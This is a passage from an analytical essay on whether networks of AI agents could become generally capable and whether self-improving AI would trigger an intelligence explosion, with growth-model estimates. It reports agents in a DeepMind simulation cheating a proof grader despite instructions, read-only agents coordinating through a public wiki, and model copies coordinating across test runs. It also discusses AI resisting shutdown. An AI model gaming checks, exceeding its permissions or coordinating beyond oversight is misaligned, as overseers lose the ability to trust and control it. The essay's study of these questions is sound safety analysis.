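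Other projects show what teams of agents can do, but not that a team was necessary. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes setting 16 agents to write a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions for a chip. Over nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of $20,000, they wrote 100,000 lines of code that could build the core of the Linux operating system. ZenML's *Multi-Agent AI System for Advanced Mathematical Research and Proof Generation* (2026) reports that 60 agents working on the Riemann zeta function sorted themselves into roles such as generating ideas and checking them. They raised the share of the function's zeros proven to lie where the Riemann hypothesis predicts from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. AI later helped to prove the full hypothesis, in November 2026. *DeepMind Says Gemini 4 Agents Proved a 42-Year-Old Maths Conjecture*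 (Faisal, 2026) reports that in December DeepMind's multi-agent system Cogentic generated the arguments for a proof of a 1984 conjecture in number theory.

A search through DNA databases used a team of agents more simply, to look in many places at once. *Anthropic's Claude Discovers New Enzyme System* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that about 950 Claude agents analysed more than 200,000 sequences. One agent spotted unusual repeats by eye, according to *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026). The repeats led to an enzyme system that resembles CRISPR, the bacterial machinery behind modern gene editing. If each agent working separately has a one in a thousand chance of noticing such repeats, there is a 61% chance that at least one of 950 will.

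How far the agents found the enzymes by themselves is disputed. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says they worked with only high-level direction from scientists. In October, CNN reported that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research in Copenhagen, called the finding essentially the same as unpublished work that the team there had shared with Claude. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search to a greater extent than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic has said that it did not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists cannot read them.

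DeepMind's simulated mathematics conference came closest to a community of researchers. Its 100 agents ran on the same Gemini model but had different scientific personas. Pixel Magazine's *Deepmind encheu uma sala com 100 agentes de IA* (2026) describes a public forum, private messages and a shared library of knowledge. The agents worked on 71 conjectures, from easy exercises to open problems, and had solved 37 honestly when one of them discovered a flaw in the software that graded the proofs. According to Constantin's *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* (2026), the trick spread within 27 minutes and 14% of the agents used it although their instructions forbade cheating, which suggests that shared memory spreads bad methods as efficiently as good ones.

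The members of these teams were copies of general models, not narrow systems. Genewein and colleagues observe that specialisation in such teams is often superficial, a matter of different prompts. The gains come mostly from many copies working at once. The experiments therefore support the claim that general systems can do more together than alone, but they hardly test whether narrow systems can combine into a general one.

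### The debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about a similar question in 2008 on a blog they both wrote for. Yudkowsky thought that broad ability could come from one compact design. He pointed out that human brains are a few times larger than chimpanzees' and built on much the same plan, yet only people have travelled to the moon. He concluded that a modest number of improvements to a mind's basic design could make it better at nearly everything, and that one project might find them well before anyone else.

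Hanson thought ability comes mostly from accumulating a huge number of tools, facts and skills, which no project could collect alone. He imagined a company whose tools were so good at improving one another that it outgrew the rest of the economy, and asked why investors should believe in it. Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse, tried in the 1960s to build tools that would help people build better tools. His ideas changed computing, but they spread through the industry, and his own laboratory never pulled far ahead.

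In 2017 Yudkowsky pointed to AlphaGo Zero, whose simple design was enough to play Go at a superhuman level. Hanson replied that success in one game was weak evidence about systems that need many different skills. Language models are better evidence for Yudkowsky's side. One design and one training method produced models that write, translate and program, and that outperformed many separate tools. Hanson had expected much more of the work to go into specialised parts.

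Other developments fit Hanson's view better. The design is compact, but the models learned from text that millions of people wrote, and training them took an industry's worth of chips. Google published the transformer in 2017 and its rivals adopted it, so the idea gave no single company a lasting lead. Even the Fermat proof depended on outside tools, including Lean, Prove2Me and a library of mathematics that volunteers had built over years. Yudkowsky was more accurate about what a general system would look like, and Hanson about what it would take to build one. This evidence doesn't settle whether one company could gain a lasting lead once AI does most of the research.

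### Whether it could happen without anyone arranging it

In the strongest version of the idea, a network becomes general even though nobody intended it to. Tomašev and colleagues think this could happen without a central coordinator if agents can find one another and buy the skills they lack.

Agents have already started to communicate without anyone planning it. In the newsletter *Import AI 472*, Anthropic co-founder Clark (2026) describes 18,000 posts that agents left on an obscure German wiki. The agents, which identified themselves as OpenAI's, were assigned to look things up on the web and had permission only to read. They used the wiki to pool answers and share techniques. OpenAI has acknowledged the incident. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reports that copies of Claude Mythos 5 coordinated through public code repositories across separate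 test runs.

These cases make unplanned cooperation much more plausible than it was when Drexler wrote. But the agents were general models with similar tasks, and they mostly used their contact with each other to finish those tasks. Posting on the wiki fell sharply a day after OpenAI found out. Nobody has reported a network that gained a broad new range of abilities this way, let alone one made of narrow systems.

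The human brain is at least one example of a general intelligence formed from simple parts. Neurons are far narrower than any AI service. But evolution spent hundreds of millions of years selecting whole animals, so it favoured arrangements of neurons that worked well together. A market selects each service by whether customers pay for it. That may produce a very wide range of services, just as the human economy produces things that no one person could make. But the human economy consists of people, who were already general. A market also leaves gaps wherever nobody expects a profit.

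Drexler's model therefore depends mostly on the service that fills gaps. A network can handle a truly unfamiliar task only if something in it can work out what the task requires and build a system to do it. Drexler would divide that work among specialized systems too, and this may be possible, but developers have found it easier to give the whole job to a general model. A general network of narrow systems would now probably contain a general model that people had put there.

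### Broad ability does not require a single goal

Even a network that could do every task might not have a coherent goal. Economists describe an agent with consistent preferences as maximising one quantity, its utility, but a group of such agents need not have consistent preferences. Suppose three purchasing agents choose between suppliers X, Y and Z by majority vote. The first ranks them X, Y, Z, the second Y, Z, X, and the third Z, X, Y. Two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X, so the group's preferences form a cycle with no favourite.

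Drexler also argues that a client can ask one service for a plan and pay a competitor to find fault with it. This check would be useless if both services were the same agent. He adds that a program that only turns inputs into outputs can't make a deal with its rivals.

Many agents in 2026, by contrast, keep notes, exchange messages and often run on the same model, which could make it easier for them to act together. The 100 agents at the DeepMind conference all had the same model and core instructions, but that was not enough to make them follow a common course of action. Some cheated, about a quarter reported the cheating, and others carried on with their mathematics.

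A company could deliberately give its agents a single goal and a manager that enforces it. Drexler concedes that there is no sharp line between the AI services he describes and a unified agent, and that people will probably build unified agents unless someone prevents it. His services would make building them easier. A single goal therefore seems more likely to come from an owner than from the network itself, but a network could be dangerous without one. Tomašev and colleagues point out that most safety methods examine one model at a time. Every member of a network could pass its tests even if the members together could do something that none of them could do alone.

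## The argument that a self-improving machine would become superintelligent

An AI with broad abilities, whether it is one model or a network of agents, might be able to improve those abilities itself. Many writers think that repeated self-improvement could take a machine from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Nobody has seen this happen, so their argument depends on a series of premises, and critics have disputed different ones.

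### Turing's child machine

In "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950), Alan Turing estimated how long it would take to write an intelligent program by hand. He could produce about a thousand digits of program a day, so at his pace about 60 people might finish in 50 years if they never had to throw anything away. He wanted a quicker method, so he proposed writing a program that imitated a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and he expected teaching the machine to take about as much work as teaching a child. In *Self-improving AI*, Hall (2007) puts that work at less than 1% of the effort of writing the whole program by hand.

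Language models resemble Turing's child machine in one respect, because they get most of their abilities from text and not from rules that programmers wrote. But Turing's proposal only required the machine to learn, not to redesign the way it learned. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave AI its name, went further and listed self-improvement among seven topics to study.

### Good's argument in four premises

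The classic argument comes from I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes during the Second World War. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined such a machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. His reasoning takes up only a few sentences. With the assumptions he left unstated, it goes like this:

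1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine will be able to design better machines than people can.
3. The machine will use that ability, either because people tell it to or for reasons of its own.
4. Each new machine will be able to design a better one in turn, and the improvements won't shrink too quickly.

If all four claims are true, machine intelligence will rise far above the human level. Good called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it.

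The second premise is the reason the machine could improve on itself. People designed it, so it can't be better than the best machine people can design. A better designer could exceed that limit and therefore build something better than itself.

But Good compared his machine with individual people, and it takes thousands of specialists working together to design an advanced computer or a language model, using tools that earlier specialists built. A machine cleverer than any one of them might still not outdo the whole group. Many copies of the machine might, if they can work together as well as people with different training do.

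### The proportionality thesis

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) gives the argument a more careful form. He uses "singularity" to mean an intelligence explosion of the kind Good described. In his terms, AI is at least as intelligent as an average person, AI+ is more intelligent than any person, and AI++ is as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. He argues that there will be AI within centuries, AI+ within decades of that, and AI++ within decades of AI+. Each step holds only if nothing such as a war, a lack of interest or a deliberate ban stops intelligent systems from using their abilities.

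For the first step, he points out that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too. The second step depends on how people build the first AI. Ordinary reproduction makes intelligent beings, but parents can't get cleverer children simply by doing it better. Developers who use machine learning can usually improve the learning method or extend the training, so a machine made this way is likely to have a better successor. The record of language models since 2010 supports this.

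The last step, from AI+ to AI++, needs what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the one before, intelligence grows a hundredfold in 49 generations. If the gain is 10% the first time, 5% the second, 2.5% the third and so on, an endless series of generations raises intelligence by only about 21% in total. Every machine builds a better one in both cases, so it isn't enough to show that a machine could improve on itself. The thesis only has to hold for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence.

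Chalmers offers little evidence for the proportionality thesis. He remarks that a fairly small difference in design ability between Turing and an average person made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. The philosopher David Thorstad objects that this is a single example from the early days of computing, when the easiest discoveries had yet to be made. He adds, in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), that Turing's talent for design isn't the same as intelligence, since some of his contemporaries may have been more intelligent and still unable to do what he did. Both objections are fair. None of the 26 commentaries that a journal published on Chalmers's 2010 paper concentrated on the thesis, which mildly disappointed him, since he had named it as the most promising place to attack.

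### Optimisation power and recalcitrance

Nick Bostrom divided the problem differently in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he proposed a simple ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of design effort that goes into improving the system, adjusted for quality. Recalcitrance is the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. Suppose that the system does all the work on itself and that its optimisation power equals its intelligence, I. What happens then depends on how recalcitrance changes as I rises:

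| Recalcitrance | Rate when I = 1 | Rate when I = 2 | Rate when I = 4 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| falls as 1/I | 1 | 4 | 16 | infinite in a finite time |
| stays constant | 1 | 2 | 4 | exponential growth |
| rises as I | 1 | 1 | 1 | growth in a straight line |
| rises as I² | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | slower and slower growth |

In Bostrom's best-known model, recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to intelligence (1/I). According to Thorstad, intelligence in that model grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months, which no physical system could do. Bostrom based the falling recalcitrance on Moore's law, the trend for the number of transistors on a chip to double about every two years, combined with progress in software. He supposed that a system's capacity doubles every 18 months with constant human effort, so each unit of improvement must take less effort than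 the last.

Thorstad replies that the effort wasn't constant. The research needed for each doubling of chip capacity rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. This weakens Bostrom's case less than it seems to, because Bostrom defines recalcitrance as the effort per unit, not per doubling. At one doubling every two years, the last doubling added more than a million times as many transistors as the first, so the research effort per added transistor still fell enormously.

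Thorstad's other, more damaging reply is that a chip with a million times as many transistors isn't a million times as intelligent and doesn't do a million times as much research. We therefore can't infer from Moore's law how hard it is to increase intelligence.

Bostrom also gave reasons to expect low recalcitrance around the time machines reach the human level. Engineers might quickly improve the first computer emulation of a human brain, feed a system far more text, or run it on better hardware. Thorstad accepts all of these possibilities but sees no reason to think the improvements would continue long enough to produce superintelligence. Bostrom also suggested that one clever insight might be enough, or that a system might start to improve rapidly once it became good at general reasoning. Both are possible, but as Thorstad points out, relying on them means assuming much of what the argument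 is supposed to prove.

### Improvement that nobody ordered

A machine that could improve itself might not do so, but the computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave a reason to expect that it would in "The Basic AI Drives" (2008). Almost any goal is easier to reach with better abilities, so a system that plans ahead has a reason to improve itself. A machine whose only goal was to win at chess would win more games if it could think faster, so it would have a reason to rewrite its code or get more computers. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) calls self-improvement an instrumental goal of almost any AGI, meaning one it would pursue as a means to something else.

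Omohundro also expected such a system to move resources between its parts. In Yampolskiy's description, the system would take memory or computing time from a part that gained little from it and give it to one that would gain more.

The argument applies only if the system has a goal that extends beyond its current task and knows that it can change itself. A program that converts dates from one calendar to another gains nothing by becoming a better planner. The improvement also has to be worth the resources it takes, and the system has to expect the improved version to keep the same goal. Omohundro thought that systems would try to protect their goals, which could work against self-improvement. If a machine couldn't be sure that its successor would have the same goal, it might do better not to build one. Chalmers also mentions this possibility.

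An agent does not need to want to become more capable if developers assign it the work of improving AI. AI companies already have agents write training software and run experiments on new models. Good's third premise is therefore easier to defend when developers order the improvement than when a machine pursues it unprompted, as long as companies want better models.

Who starts the process still affects what happens next. Developers choose which abilities to improve and can stop if they dislike what they see, while a system acting for its own reasons would improve whichever abilities served its goal and might resist being stopped. Chalmers thought a decision not to continue was the most likely thing to prevent an intelligence explosion. But when he discussed this at the US military academy at West Point, the cadets and staff generally agreed that their government wouldn't stop the research,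 because a foreign power might then develop the technology first.

### Which premise each objection attacks

Most of the disagreement is about Good's fourth premise, that the improvements continue and stay large enough:

| Objection | Premise | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| "Intelligence" has no clear measure | 1, 2 and 4 | clearer concepts |
| One clever machine can't replace a research community | 2 | tests of what AI research teams achieve |
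| The machine or its owners may choose not to go on | 3 | tests of AI behaviour, political decisions |
| Self-improving programs always stall | 4 | experiments with newer systems |
| Ideas get harder to find | 4 | measuring research effort against progress |
| A bottleneck holds up the whole process | 4 | measuring whether AI labour can replace scarce resources |
| Growth runs into physical limits | 4 | physics and engineering |

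Searle's Chinese room isn't in the table because it concerns minds and not abilities, and Chalmers sets it aside by defining intelligence through behaviour.

### The bootstrap fallacy and Eurisko

For half a century, researchers tried to write programs that would keep improving themselves, but every program stalled. Many in the field concluded that unlimited self-improvement was impossible and called belief in it the bootstrap fallacy. According to Hall, the early programs failed in one of two ways. Some learned from experience, but only within an area their programmers had defined beforehand, and others were general but learned only when somebody reprogrammed them.

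Douglas Lenat's programs came closest to success. AM, which he wrote in the 1970s, started with about a hundred simple mathematical ideas and a set of rules of thumb for changing and combining them. It rediscovered prime numbers and the conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Its ideas then got worse because it kept using the same rules in areas where they worked poorly.

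Lenat's next program, Eurisko, could also change the rules of thumb. In 1981 it designed a fleet of spaceships that won a national tournament of the war game Traveller, and it won again the next year after the organisers changed the rules. Lenat had regularly gone through its results and thrown out the bad ones, and he gave himself about 60% of the credit. Eurisko could also rate a rule too highly, as when one rule added its own name to the list of those that had discovered something useful.

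Eurisko also stopped making progress. Lenat and John Seely Brown explained why in "Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work" (1983). A mathematical idea took only a few lines in AM's programming language, so a small change to those lines often produced another meaningful idea. The rules of thumb took many more lines, and a small change usually broke them, so making small changes worked well for developing mathematical ideas but badly for improving the rules themselves.

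Hall accepts this record but denies that it proves anything about all possible machines. He asks whether there is a level of ability at which a learner can keep improving without limit. No animal has reached that level, and a chimpanzee will never build a machine even as clever as itself. A more general reason for doubt is that a program learns quickly only if it starts with strong assumptions about what it will find, and those assumptions limit what else it can learn.

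Hall answers that some processes have kept going. Evolution also searches by making changes and keeping what works, and if it had the same weakness as AM, it should have stopped at single-celled life. Science is the better example. A scientist has limited time and memory and may cling to a wrong idea for a whole career, but somebody else with different assumptions eventually finds the mistake. Hall concludes that the scientific community has no visible limit, and that if people can build a machine with human intelligence, they can build a community of such machines.

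Hall defends Good's conclusion but sets a stricter condition for it. He thinks the process would need many machines at the level of research scientists, not a single machine of average intelligence, so he expected it to start later and go more slowly than Good's argument suggests. He also predicted that the first human-level AIs would be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers". Instead, AI agents became useful programmers while driverless vehicles were still working in only a few places, which removes one of his reasons for expecting delay.

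The bootstrap objection still applies to programs that work only on themselves. Models that repeatedly rewrite their own answers stop improving after a few rounds, much as Eurisko did. The objection applies less well to AI companies, because they keep adding new experiments, data and chips, and people still correct the mistakes. It is unclear from Eurisko's history, or otherwise, whether the process would stall without those people.

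### The argument without a measure of intelligence

Another common objection is that "intelligence" is too vague for anyone to say that it will explode. *AGI Safety Literature Review* lists this among the criticisms the computer scientist Toby Walsh made in 2016. Walsh also asked why rapid self-improvement should begin at the human level.

Chalmers answers the first criticism by restating the argument without the word "intelligence". The argument then needs only two connected abilities. The first, which might be programming, helps a system create successors with more of that ability. The second is one that people care about, such as scientific reasoning. If programming ability explodes and scientific reasoning rises with it, the result is just as important whatever anyone calls it. Thorstad agreed in a 2025 interview on the podcast Into AI Safety, *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*,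 that the vagueness of "intelligence" doesn't defeat the argument.

How closely abilities are connected is an empirical question, and the connection may be weak. A machine that is better at programming may well be better at science too, but it's less clear that it would be wiser.

On the second criticism, Chalmers grants that the process could in principle begin with a system far below the human level, if it were good at improving itself. The mathematician John von Neumann, whom Yampolskiy quotes, had similarly suggested that machines below a critical level of complexity build only machines simpler than themselves, while those above it can build more complex ones. Human beings may be above that level, but the argument does not require them to be exactly at it.

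Replacing the word doesn't settle which scale to use. Thorstad argues that intelligence rises much more slowly than computing power. He cites Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction. But every 400 points of chess rating multiply the expected odds of winning by about ten, so a linear gain in rating is exponential growth in the odds. Chalmers had already noted that his argument can succeed on one measure of intelligence and fail on another.

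Since neither scale is the correct one, it makes more sense to measure how much better each system is at AI research than the last, which is what Good's fourth premise is about. A company could compare how long the same research takes with the old system and the new one.

### Harder ideas, bottlenecks and physical limits

Thorstad's main objection is that good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easy fish are caught first and the rest are deeper and warier. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than 40 new drugs approved in the United States, but by the 2000s it led to fewer than one. Rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, yet the growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Thorstad thinks AI systems doing research would face the same difficulty, because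 it comes from the problems themselves.

This is good evidence that each improvement will take more work than the last, but that is compatible with Good's argument. Suppose a system with twice the ability does twice as much research per month. If each doubling of ability takes 50% more research than the one before, it takes only three-quarters as long. If each doubling takes three times as much research, it takes 50% longer. The outcome therefore depends on whether research effort grows faster than the difficulty, which only measurement can show. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) concludes that diminishing returns probably wouldn't prevent an explosion, but it relies on limited data and simplified models.

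A trend measured over a few doublings may not continue for dozens more, and Thorstad is right that superintelligence in Chalmers's sense could need a great many doublings. Chalmers replies that even a limited gain in intelligence would have some of the same effects if the machines also became much faster.

Bottlenecks are a separate problem because the slowest part of a job limits how much faster the whole job can go, as Amdahl's formula shows for teams of agents. Thorstad mentions mining materials, building factories and generating power as steps that are unlikely to become thousands of times faster overnight. A defender can answer that better software doesn't always need new factories. But AI researchers also need computing power for experiments, and a million brilliant agents might spend most of their time waiting for it. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025)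 reduces this dispute to how easily research labour can replace computing power, which economists can try to estimate.

Physical limits will eventually end any growth. Thorstad points out that transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom. Chalmers accepts that there are limits but thinks human brains are unlikely to be anywhere near them. The existence of a limit therefore doesn't settle whether a self-improving machine would become superintelligent, because growth could stop just above the human level or far above it.

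Thorstad also thinks that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, because fast growth often turns out to be temporary. He gives the example of the human population. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a curve to its past growth, and the curve reached infinity in November 2026. That month has passed, and the population was a little over 8 billion.

One reader of *Summary*, an online digest of Thorstad's paper, asked why the growth would have to be sustained, since a few days of it might be enough for machines to far surpass people. Another argued that economic growth has sped up over the long run, so further acceleration wouldn't be extraordinary. Part of this disagreement is about definitions. A burst of growth that took machines well past people and then stopped wouldn't count as Thorstad's singularity, but it would probably still worry most people.

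### The weak and strong singularity hypotheses

Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025), in *Rebooting the Singularity*, build their reply to the critics on this point. They divide the hypothesis into a weak and a strong version (unrelated to Yampolskiy's weak and strong self-improvement). They argue that the weak version is nearly as worrying for safety, has much better arguments behind it, and survives most of the objections. They also defend the strong version with a new mathematical model and evidence about progress in machine learning, though Kirk-Giannini has acknowledged two errors in their figures on returns to research.

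Thorstad told Into AI Safety that the weak hypothesis is a different claim. Its supporters, he said, expect AI to improve and become general, but no longer insist that the improvement will accelerate or leave people behind by orders of magnitude. He sees this as a retreat from what earlier writers claimed. He is right that evidence for the weak version doesn't support Good's conclusion. But people who worry about AI may have good reason to care more about the weak version, because a machine could be dangerous long before it was as far above people as people are above mice.

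The defence of the strong version depends partly on how much research many copies of one AI could do. In an online discussion of the paper, Kirk-Giannini imagined a talented researcher called Ava and a machine that could duplicate her. The copies would start with the same ideas, but they could retrain and develop new ones. A company that hired people instead would soon run out of candidates as good as Ava. He therefore expected research effort to rise roughly in proportion to the number of copies.

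A critic replied that a few extra Avas would help, but that a company full of them would share all her blind spots, and science depends on people who disagree. Hall's argument from the scientific community suggests the same worry, since he credits the community's success to scientists with different assumptions. Researchers could test this by giving the same problems to larger and larger teams of identical agents, and to teams that mix different models, and measuring how much each extra member adds.

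## When self-improvement speeds up and when it dies out

Many copies of an AI could do far more research than people do now, but each improvement they find may make the next one harder to find. In 1995, the economist Charles Jones published a simple model of how these two effects combine. He used it to explain economic growth, and most recent calculations about self-improving AI start from it.

### The growth model

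Let A stand for software efficiency, the amount of useful work an AI system gets out of a given set of computers. Let L stand for research effort, which for the moment means the number of human researchers. In Jones's model, both affect how fast A grows:

growth rate of A = c × L^λ × A^(−β)

The constant c sets the overall pace. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help. If λ were 1, twice as many researchers would make progress twice as fast, but λ is usually lower because people duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, the growth rate that the same researchers can achieve falls by about 29% each time A doubles.

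Growth stays steady only if added research effort exactly makes up for ideas getting harder to find. This requires λ times the growth rate of research effort, L, to equal β times the growth rate of software efficiency, A. Efficiency then grows λ/β times as fast as research effort, and this ratio is the returns to research, r. If r is 2, efficiency doubles twice each time the total research done so far doubles.

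Suppose that AI takes over all the research while the number of computers stays fixed. Each doubling of efficiency lets the same computers run twice as many copies, so L grows in proportion to A. Substituting A for L makes the growth rate proportional to A^(λ − β). Progress therefore speeds up if λ is larger than β (r above 1), slows down if λ is smaller (r below 1), and keeps doubling efficiency at regular intervals if they are equal.

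The table compares two cases with β = 0.5 and a first doubling that takes one month:

| | λ = 0.6 (r = 1.2) | λ = 0.35 (r = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling, compared with the last | 0.93 times as long | 1.11 times as long |
| Eleventh doubling | 0.5 months | 2.8 months |
| First ten doublings together | 7.5 months | 17 months |
| Doublings in the first year | 23 | 8 |

If r is 1.2, the first doubling takes 1 month, the second 0.93 months, the third 0.87 months, and so on. Even with infinitely many doublings, these times would add up to only about 15 months.

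That can't happen with real computers. Any task takes some minimum amount of computing, so A has a ceiling, and r has to fall to zero as A approaches it. Genewein and colleagues expect frictions to bend such a curve into an S shape long before it nears infinity. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) gives the human population as an example of growth that sped up for a long time. The population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million to 400 million, but only 40 to double from 3.2 billion to 6.4 billion. Its growth has slowed since.

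Nobody knows how far AI software can improve before it reaches a limit. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue that there is no reason for that limit to be just above the first AI that can do all AI research. Developers will probably train that AI with far more computation than a human brain performs by adulthood, which suggests that much better methods exist.

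Progress can be fast even while it is dying out. With r at 0.7, efficiency in the table doubles eight times in the first year, a 256-fold gain. The value of r determines whether progress speeds up or slows down, and the gap between λ and β determines how sharply. Forethought's example sets λ at 1 because it ignores duplicated work. With r at 0.7, each doubling then takes 35% longer than the last, compared with 11% in the table, but efficiency still improves about 30-fold in a little under a year.

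### Published estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r from the years when people did all the work, by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. For algorithms in general, Eth and Davidson found that the median efficiency on large problems rose 28% a year, while the numbers of American programming jobs and computer science degrees rose about 7% a year. That gives an r of 4, which they advise treating with great caution. For image recognition, which has better data, the research group Epoch AI estimated r at 1.4.

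Eth and Davidson estimated a range of 1 to 4. They went higher than some of the measurements because these cover only efficiency, not new abilities. They lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2 for a loop that runs on fixed hardware, since past researchers had more computers to experiment with every year. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, made similar adjustments and arrived at 1.2.

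In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) measured research effort on language models by the number of published papers. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) used staff numbers instead. Efficiency had grown about 2.5-fold a year and staff at leading laboratories about 2.4-fold, so the estimate of r was barely above 1.

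| Estimate | Main data | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Epoch AI | computer chess | 0.8 | 0.5–1.1 |
| Forethought, fixed hardware | several fields | none given | 0.5–2 |
| Davidson and Houlden | computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.9 | 1.1–3.2 |
| Tadepalli | language models | 1.1 | 0.5–2.5 |

All but one of these ranges include 1, so we can't tell from the data whether the loop would speed up. The measurements also have problems that more data of the same kind wouldn't fix. Ho and Whitfill point out that papers on language don't capture ideas from other fields. The transformer, for example, uses a technique inspired by work on computer vision. Staff counts at AI companies leave out academics, whose numbers have probably grown more slowly, and including them would raise r. Most of the efficiency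 data also concern the cost of training a model, but the number of copies a company can run depends on the cost of running it. Tadepalli's main figure measures that cost, though it comes from a small set of models over a short period.

Jones wrote the model for economies that grow a few per cent a year, and Ho and Whitfill doubt that it still works when research effort grows by orders of magnitude within a few years. The model puts no limit on how much research can happen at once, so under its assumptions a large enough staff could make almost any amount of progress in five minutes. In reality, people have to wait for one experiment to finish before they can plan the next. The model also treats more copies of an AI as equivalent to a better AI, although even infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would contribute little to research.

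Davidson and Houlden nevertheless used their estimate to forecast how much the loop would speed up AI progress. They give about a 60% chance that it would produce more than three years of progress in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would produce more than ten years of progress in that time. The forecast starts when AI can do all of the research, much of which people still do today.

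### The work that AI cannot do

Amdahl's law limits the gains from adding agents to a team, and it also limits how much AI can speed up research while people still do part of it. Suppose a project takes 100 days and AI speeds up 80% of the work tenfold. Those 80 days shrink to 8, but the 20 days of human work remain, so the project finishes in 28 days, about 3.6 times as fast. Even infinitely fast AI would leave those 20 days, so the speedup could never exceed fivefold.

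This calculation assumes that researchers need every task in fixed proportions. They might instead do more of the tasks that AI makes easier, such as analysing old results thoroughly, and less of the others. Tadepalli allows for moderate substitution of this kind, taking the value from a model of AI and economic growth. With 20% of the tasks left to people, the ceiling then rises from fivefold to about 62-fold.

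The ceiling also rises as AI learns to do more of the tasks, so Tadepalli sets two conditions for an explosion. Efficiency has to improve fast enough to supply ever more AI labour, which is the usual condition that r be above 1, and the share of tasks that only people can do has to shrink fast enough. The remaining human tasks limit progress if only efficiency improves, while a company whose AI only learns new tasks has to spread the same computers over more and more of them.

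To estimate how fast the human share is shrinking, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model completes in half its attempts. If AI research contains the same mix of short and long tasks as METR's tests, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that people still do. On this evidence, the human share is shrinking more than fast enough, and efficiency is the likelier obstacle. Both conditions held in 49% of simulations that drew values from the published ranges, though Tadepalli warns that this isn't the probability of an explosion.

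The result about the human share depends on the strong assumption that a task's length is what makes it hard for AI. Some short tasks may be hard to automate for other reasons. Choosing which of ten promising ideas to pursue might take an experienced researcher an hour, but a model that can work alone for a week won't necessarily choose well.

### From faster coding to faster research

Companies report larger gains in coding than in any other part of AI research. Anthropic says its contributors merged eight times as much code per person in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, worked out what this would mean for research as a whole.

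Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding and half on other work, such as planning and interpreting experiments. In the simplest version of Kwa's model, their output is the square root of the amount of code multiplied by the square root of the amount of other work. If AI lets them produce eight times as much code but doesn't help with the other work, they become √8, or about 2.8, times as productive.

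Kwa found that, over a range of middle cases, the answer hardly depends on how well extra code can make up for a lack of other work, because the eightfold rise already rules out some possibilities. For example, suppose code were useless without a matching amount of other work. Researchers could at most double their other work by giving up coding entirely, so they could use at most twice the code and would have had no reason to write even three times as much.

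The weakest part of the argument is the eightfold rise, because a line of code in 2026 may be worth less than a line in 2023. In a METR trial with early-2025 tools, programmers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. If the true figure is about 1.8, near the middle of that range, the real increase in code is 4.4-fold and the gain in productivity is about 2.1-fold. People also now write programs they wouldn't have bothered with before, and many of these contribute little to research. Kwa's best guess for the productivity gain is about 2.5-fold, but some colleagues at METR think a single measure can't support such a firm conclusion.

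AI progress speeds up by less than researchers' productivity does, because it also depends on computing power. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has suggested giving labour a weight of 0.55 and computing power 0.45. With these weights, making researchers 2.8 times as productive speeds up progress by a factor of 2.8^0.55, or about 1.8. To double the pace without more computing power, a company would need researchers to be 3.5 times as productive. This may be why Anthropic reported far more code in 2026 but said in April that AI had not come close to doubling its overall rate of progress.

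### Whether thought can replace experiments

AI researchers would still need computers to test their ideas, however fast they could think. They might make up for a shortage of computing power by planning their experiments better. How far they could do this is perhaps the most important open question about self-improvement through software alone.

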